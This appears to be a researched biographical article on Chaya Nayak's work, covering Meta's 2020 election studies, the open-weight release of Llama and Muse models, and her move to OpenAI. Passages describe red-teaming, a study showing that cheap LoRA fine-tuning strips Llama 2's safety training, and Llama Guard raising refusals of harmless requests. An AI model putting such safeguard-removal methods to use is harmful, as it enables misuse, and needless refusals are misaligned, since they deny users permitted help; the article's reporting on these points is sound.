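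In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook had made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to suppress false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Bagchi and colleagues measured the effect using the links data that Nayak's team had released to academics. From 3 November 2020 to early March 2021, the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources was about 24 per cent lower than in the surrounding months. For part of the experiment, the algorithm was therefore stricter than the one people normally had.

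A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes account for only part of the finding. Guess and colleagues found 41 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithm's feed than in the newest-first feed. The period that Bagchi and colleagues identified covers a little over half of the experiment. If the changes cut untrustworthy content in the algorithm's feed by 24 per cent on those days and didn't affect the newest-first feed, the gap without them would have been about 32 per cent. If the changes were in force throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been about 22 per cent. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, so these figures are only a guide.

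Guess and colleagues replied that their results applied to the algorithm "used by Facebook at the time of the study", according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They said their overall conclusions stood, and that they had warned in the original paper that a different algorithm might give different results. Meta said it had been open about the changes. Michael Wagner told the editor of *Science*, Holden Thorp, that Facebook had announced them but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Thorp decided that the paper needed no correction but wanted its readers to know about the concerns, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

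### Later papers and the question of Nayak's authorship

In April 2025 the team published another analysis of the people who had logged off. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer 2023, updated 2025) reports that leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 standard deviations. That is less than psychological interventions typically achieve. The improvement from leaving Instagram wasn't statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

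*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports another experiment, which removed political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the election. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and found no detectable effect on polarisation, knowledge, turnout or views of the candidates.

Some journalists who summarised Nayak's farewell post in 2025 wrote that she had co-authored research from this project. She is not listed as an author on the like-minded, deactivation or advertising papers, or on the newest-first paper by Guess and colleagues. Deen Freelon, one of the academics, told Reissman in *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* that anyone who was an author on one paper is listed on all of them. The lists differ by a few names, so the rule isn't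 exact, but her absence from all four is strong evidence that she was not an author of the studies.

She does appear in the acknowledgements of the working-paper version of *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. The researchers credit FORT with "substantial support in executing the overall project", and thank "C. Nayak" first among eleven people who helped with project management. Only the last eight names are in alphabetical order, which suggests that the first three people had larger roles. The deactivation paper's acknowledgements don't mention her. Nayak co-wrote the announcement of the study and separate papers on the disaster maps and the links data, so the journalists may have confused her publications with those of a project she helped to manage.

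## Generative AI at Meta and the move to OpenAI

In 2023, Nayak moved from FORT to generative AI, where Meta's approach to sharing was very different. Developers could download Llama and run it on their own machines, whereas academics had to analyse the links data inside Facebook's own system and couldn't take a copy.

A large language model such as Llama produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. Anyone who has the weights and fairly standard software can run the model. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes and fit on a cheap external drive, though running the model at a useful speed takes much more expensive hardware. Anyone with a copy can use it without Meta seeing the requests,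 and can train it further to change how it behaves. With a closed model, users send their requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse them or withdraw the model.

Meta called Llama open source, but "open-weight" is more accurate. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Llama didn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. Meta withheld the training data, and its licence banned some uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

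People at Meta disagreed about whether to give Llama 2 away. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, the head of fundamental research, argued that an open release would improve the model faster and more cheaply, which would help Meta catch up with its rivals (Fortune, 2024). One argument against it was that customers would get used to a free product.

### Nayak's talks and her part in Llama

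Nayak spoke in the Developer State of the Union at Meta Connect 2023, the company's developer conference, alongside three colleagues who worked mainly on virtual and mixed reality. According to Meta (2023), she explained how the company was building generative AI into its products and why it took an open approach to its models. Meta also quoted her telling developers, "We're putting these tools directly into your hands so that you can innovate," and adding that they could also "build responsibly" and contribute to the developer community.

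The passage links open access with responsibility only in general terms. Nayak described the tools as allowing developers to build responsibly, but she didn't say there what Meta should do about developers who chose not to. By then people had downloaded Llama models more than 30 million times, including 10 million times in the previous 30 days, so Meta could not have known what most of them were doing.

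According to Meta, her Llama 101 session in September 2024 covered what the models could do, possible uses for them, and the company's efforts to build a community around them. Meta's session page has a short summary but no transcript.

No public talk or interview from her years on Llama gives her views on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), catastrophic risk or regulation. Her colleagues gave the long interviews. Joe Spisak discussed Llama 3.1 two days after its release, in Sequoia Capital's *Meta's Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*. In Metacast's *How Meta wants to shape our digital future with open source AI* (2024), Ragavan Srinivasan, a vice president of product, answered questions about why Meta was giving away a model that people might misuse.

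Meta's technical papers contain little about what Nayak did. *Llama 2* (2023) thanks her and eight others for "product and technical organization support". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists her among more than 500 authors, in a section ordered alphabetically by first name. Her 2023 job title included the word "safety", so she presumably had some responsibility for it. But another product director, whom Meta identifies as Vincent G., ran the trust and safety team that worked on tools such as Llama Guard. There is therefore no good basis for crediting any particular piece of Llama's safety work to Nayak.

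### How Meta tested and trained Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 as a base model, trained only to continue text, and a chat model, trained further to answer questions helpfully and refuse dangerous requests.

For that further training, Meta asked people to compare pairs of answers and used their choices to build two scoring models, one for helpfulness (H) and one for safety (S). The researchers then combined the scores with a simple rule:

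Score = S if the request is flagged as risky or S is below 0.15; otherwise score = H

Suppose someone asks how to clean an oven, which is not a risky request. A sensible answer with a safety score of 0.9 and a helpfulness score of 0.7 gets a combined score of 0.7. An answer that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia might sound just as helpful, but if its safety score is 0.05, its combined score is also 0.05. (These scores are invented.) Meta then trained the model to produce answers with higher combined scores, and it learned to be helpful in ordinary conversations and cautious when safety was a concern.

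More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, tried to provoke harmful answers from the model, and Meta used their findings to train it further. Meta also had raters judge the answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts. The researchers warned that the results depended on the choice of prompts and the raters' judgement, and that they had tested the model only in English. They held back a version with 34 billion weights because they hadn't had time to test it enough.

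Meta published a Responsible Use Guide with the models. The guide advised developers to define their product's purpose, adapt the model to it, check both requests and answers for harmful content, and give users a way to report problems. This is sensible advice for a company building a customer service bot, but it has no effect on someone who wants the harmful content.

### Llama 3.1 and Llama Guard

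By July 2024 Meta was also testing whether a model could help people carry out serious attacks. One experiment used the largest version of Llama 3.1, which had 405 billion weights. In it, 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in hacking, attempted a hacking exercise using only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty using both the internet and the model. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model.

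In another experiment, pairs of people had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had only the internet, and others also had Llama. Specialists scored the plans, and again the model made no significant difference. Meta concluded that releasing Llama carried a low risk of helping anyone make such weapons.

These experiments were more informative than asking the model dangerous questions and counting refusals, because they measured what people could do with its help. But a study of 62 people can easily miss a modest effect, and six hours of planning is very different from months of work by a determined group. The results also apply only to that model, so they can't show that a stronger one would be safe to release.

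With Llama 3.1, Meta released several safety tools for developers to use with the model. Prompt Guard looks for attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, and Code Shield looks for insecure code in its output. The most important was Llama Guard 3, a smaller language model that checks conversations.

A developer gives Llama Guard a list of forbidden categories, such as violent crime or child sexual exploitation, along with the user's message. Llama Guard labels the message "safe", or "unsafe" with the code of the category it violates. If the message is safe, the main model writes a reply, and Llama Guard checks that too before the user sees it. The developer decides what happens to anything flagged and can change the categories, since a medical service might need to allow questions that a children's game should block.

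In Meta's tests, Llama Guard 3 cut harmful answers by 65 per cent on average, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests. A company with a reputation to protect has good reason to install it, but it works only if the person running the model does so, and someone planning a crime can leave it out.

### The argument over releasing weights

The main objection to open weights is that a developer cannot take them back. Meta had this problem with the first Llama. It gave the weights only to approved researchers in February 2023, but about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download.

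The other part of the objection is that people can remove the safety training. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), by Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, describes how they trained the largest Llama 2 chat model to comply with harmful requests, using one graphics processor and less than $200. The model then refused only about 1 per cent of the requests in two standard tests. People can also trick closed models into giving harmful answers, but the company that runs a closed model can fix the weakness for everyone at once.

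Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answered in a July 2024 letter that open models should be safer because more people could examine them. He also argued that making AI widely available would let large institutions with more computing power keep smaller bad actors in check. That December, Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president, told a Fortune conference it was "ridiculous" to imagine a world where AI was closed off behind companies' interfaces.

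The $200 experiment supports both sides to some extent. Outside researchers found a serious weakness because they had the weights, which is what Zuckerberg said would happen. But Meta could do nothing about the copies people had already downloaded. Outside scrutiny is most useful when the developer can act on the findings, and with open weights the developer can only improve the next version.

Zuckerberg's argument about large institutions depends on whether defence is easier than attack. That is plausible for cybersecurity, where a software company can use the same model to find and fix its own flaws. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because hospitals have no comparable fix for a new disease. The disagreement may not have mattered much for Llama 3.1, since Meta found little sign that the model helped attackers, but it matters more as models improve. In July 2025, a month before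 Nayak left, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

### Meta's open and closed models in 2026

Meta no longer releases the weights of its leading models, but it still releases those of some weaker ones. Muse Spark, the successor to Llama, was its first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer. It has 30 billion weights and was trained partly on Muse Spark's outputs, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. Its Apache 2.0 licence is much more permissive than Llama's. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2,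 would follow. But Meta would not say whether it would open the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's two most capable models, which customers can use only through Meta's services. Three days later, Meta released the promised open version of Muse Spark 1.2, described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion weights, uses 42 billion at a time, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

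Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it was releasing the weights and wanted the model to be harder to misuse even without outside filters. It still advises developers to add filters. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that the extra training lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by only about one point. But the training has the same weakness as Llama 2's, because people with the weights can train the model again. Meta said that the model had met its internal thresholds for release. It published detailed results with the weights but promised the full evaluation report for later, when nobody could reverse the release.

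The release arguably added little danger, since anyone looking for a powerful model to misuse already had better options. Lambert ranked Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, that had come out in the summer. He thought the licence was more likely to hold the model back. The licence requires products to display "Built with Muse", requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to get a separate licence, and also applies to the model's outputs. Lambert expected many users to ignore these terms.

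In *The Future is for Everyone* (2026), Zuckerberg makes a broader case for openness than he had before. He calls balance of power "the foundation of safety" and warns against leaving advanced AI to a few institutions. But much of the wide access he promises would come through free or cheap services that Meta runs. Such services can reach billions of people while leaving Meta in control of the AI. Users get a copy that Meta can't change or withdraw only if Meta releases the weights, which it has not done for Muse Wonder.

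### The move to OpenAI

Nayak left Meta in August 2025, before any of the Muse models came out. In her farewell post on LinkedIn, she said she had spent her last two and a half years on generative AI, "building three generations of Llama and Meta AI". The passages quoted in the press don't name the generations, but the dates fit Llama 2, 3 and 4. Business Today's *Who is Chaya Nayak, the Indian origin AI leader leaving Meta* (2025) quotes her saying that Meta taught her confidence, "boldness to chase audacious ideas", and resilience when plans failed.

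Nayak wrote that she was joining OpenAI to work with Irina Kofman on Special Initiatives. She wanted to use what she had learned in "work that will help define what comes next for technology and society". The quoted passages contain no complaint about Meta or description of her new job.

The press treated her departure as part of an exodus from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division Zuckerberg had set up that summer to build AI more capable than people. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight had both returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. Rishabh Agarwal, who had joined in April, left to take what he called "a different kind of risk". NDTV cited a Business Insider report that at least eight employees had quit within two months of the division's launch.

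Nayak's departure differed from theirs and is weak evidence of trouble in the new division. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) counted her among the "rapid exits", but she had worked at Meta for almost nine years. According to *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, she belonged to the wider superintelligence organisation, not to the TBD Lab, its small core team of recruited researchers. A Meta spokesperson said that only Knight had left the TBD Lab. Meta had also hired several researchers from OpenAI, and reportedly offered some recruits up to $300 million over four years.

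Some reports also added details about Nayak's new job. Outlook Business' *AI Poaching Spree* said she would bring her experience to "OpenAI's safety work" and suggested that she might contribute to its thinking on governance, but the quoted passages from her post mention neither topic. The idea may have come from coverage of Kofman, who had also worked on generative AI at Meta. When OpenAI hired Kofman to lead strategic initiatives, BTW reporter Tacy Ding wrote that Kofman would focus on safety and preparedness. That was her brief when she arrived, and her team's work may have changed by the time Nayak joined. Nayak said only that she would work with Kofman, not that she would lead the team.

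OpenAI has not published an account of what Special Initiatives does or has produced. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, moved to a job focused on special projects, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). Nothing public connects his new role with Kofman's team, despite the similar name.

By January 2026, when she gave her statement to Congress, Nayak was head of OpenAI's certifications and jobs platform. OpenAI had announced both projects in September 2025, within weeks of her arrival. It planned to certify people's skills in using AI and match workers who had those skills with employers. It isn't public whether this work began in Special Initiatives or she changed teams to do it.
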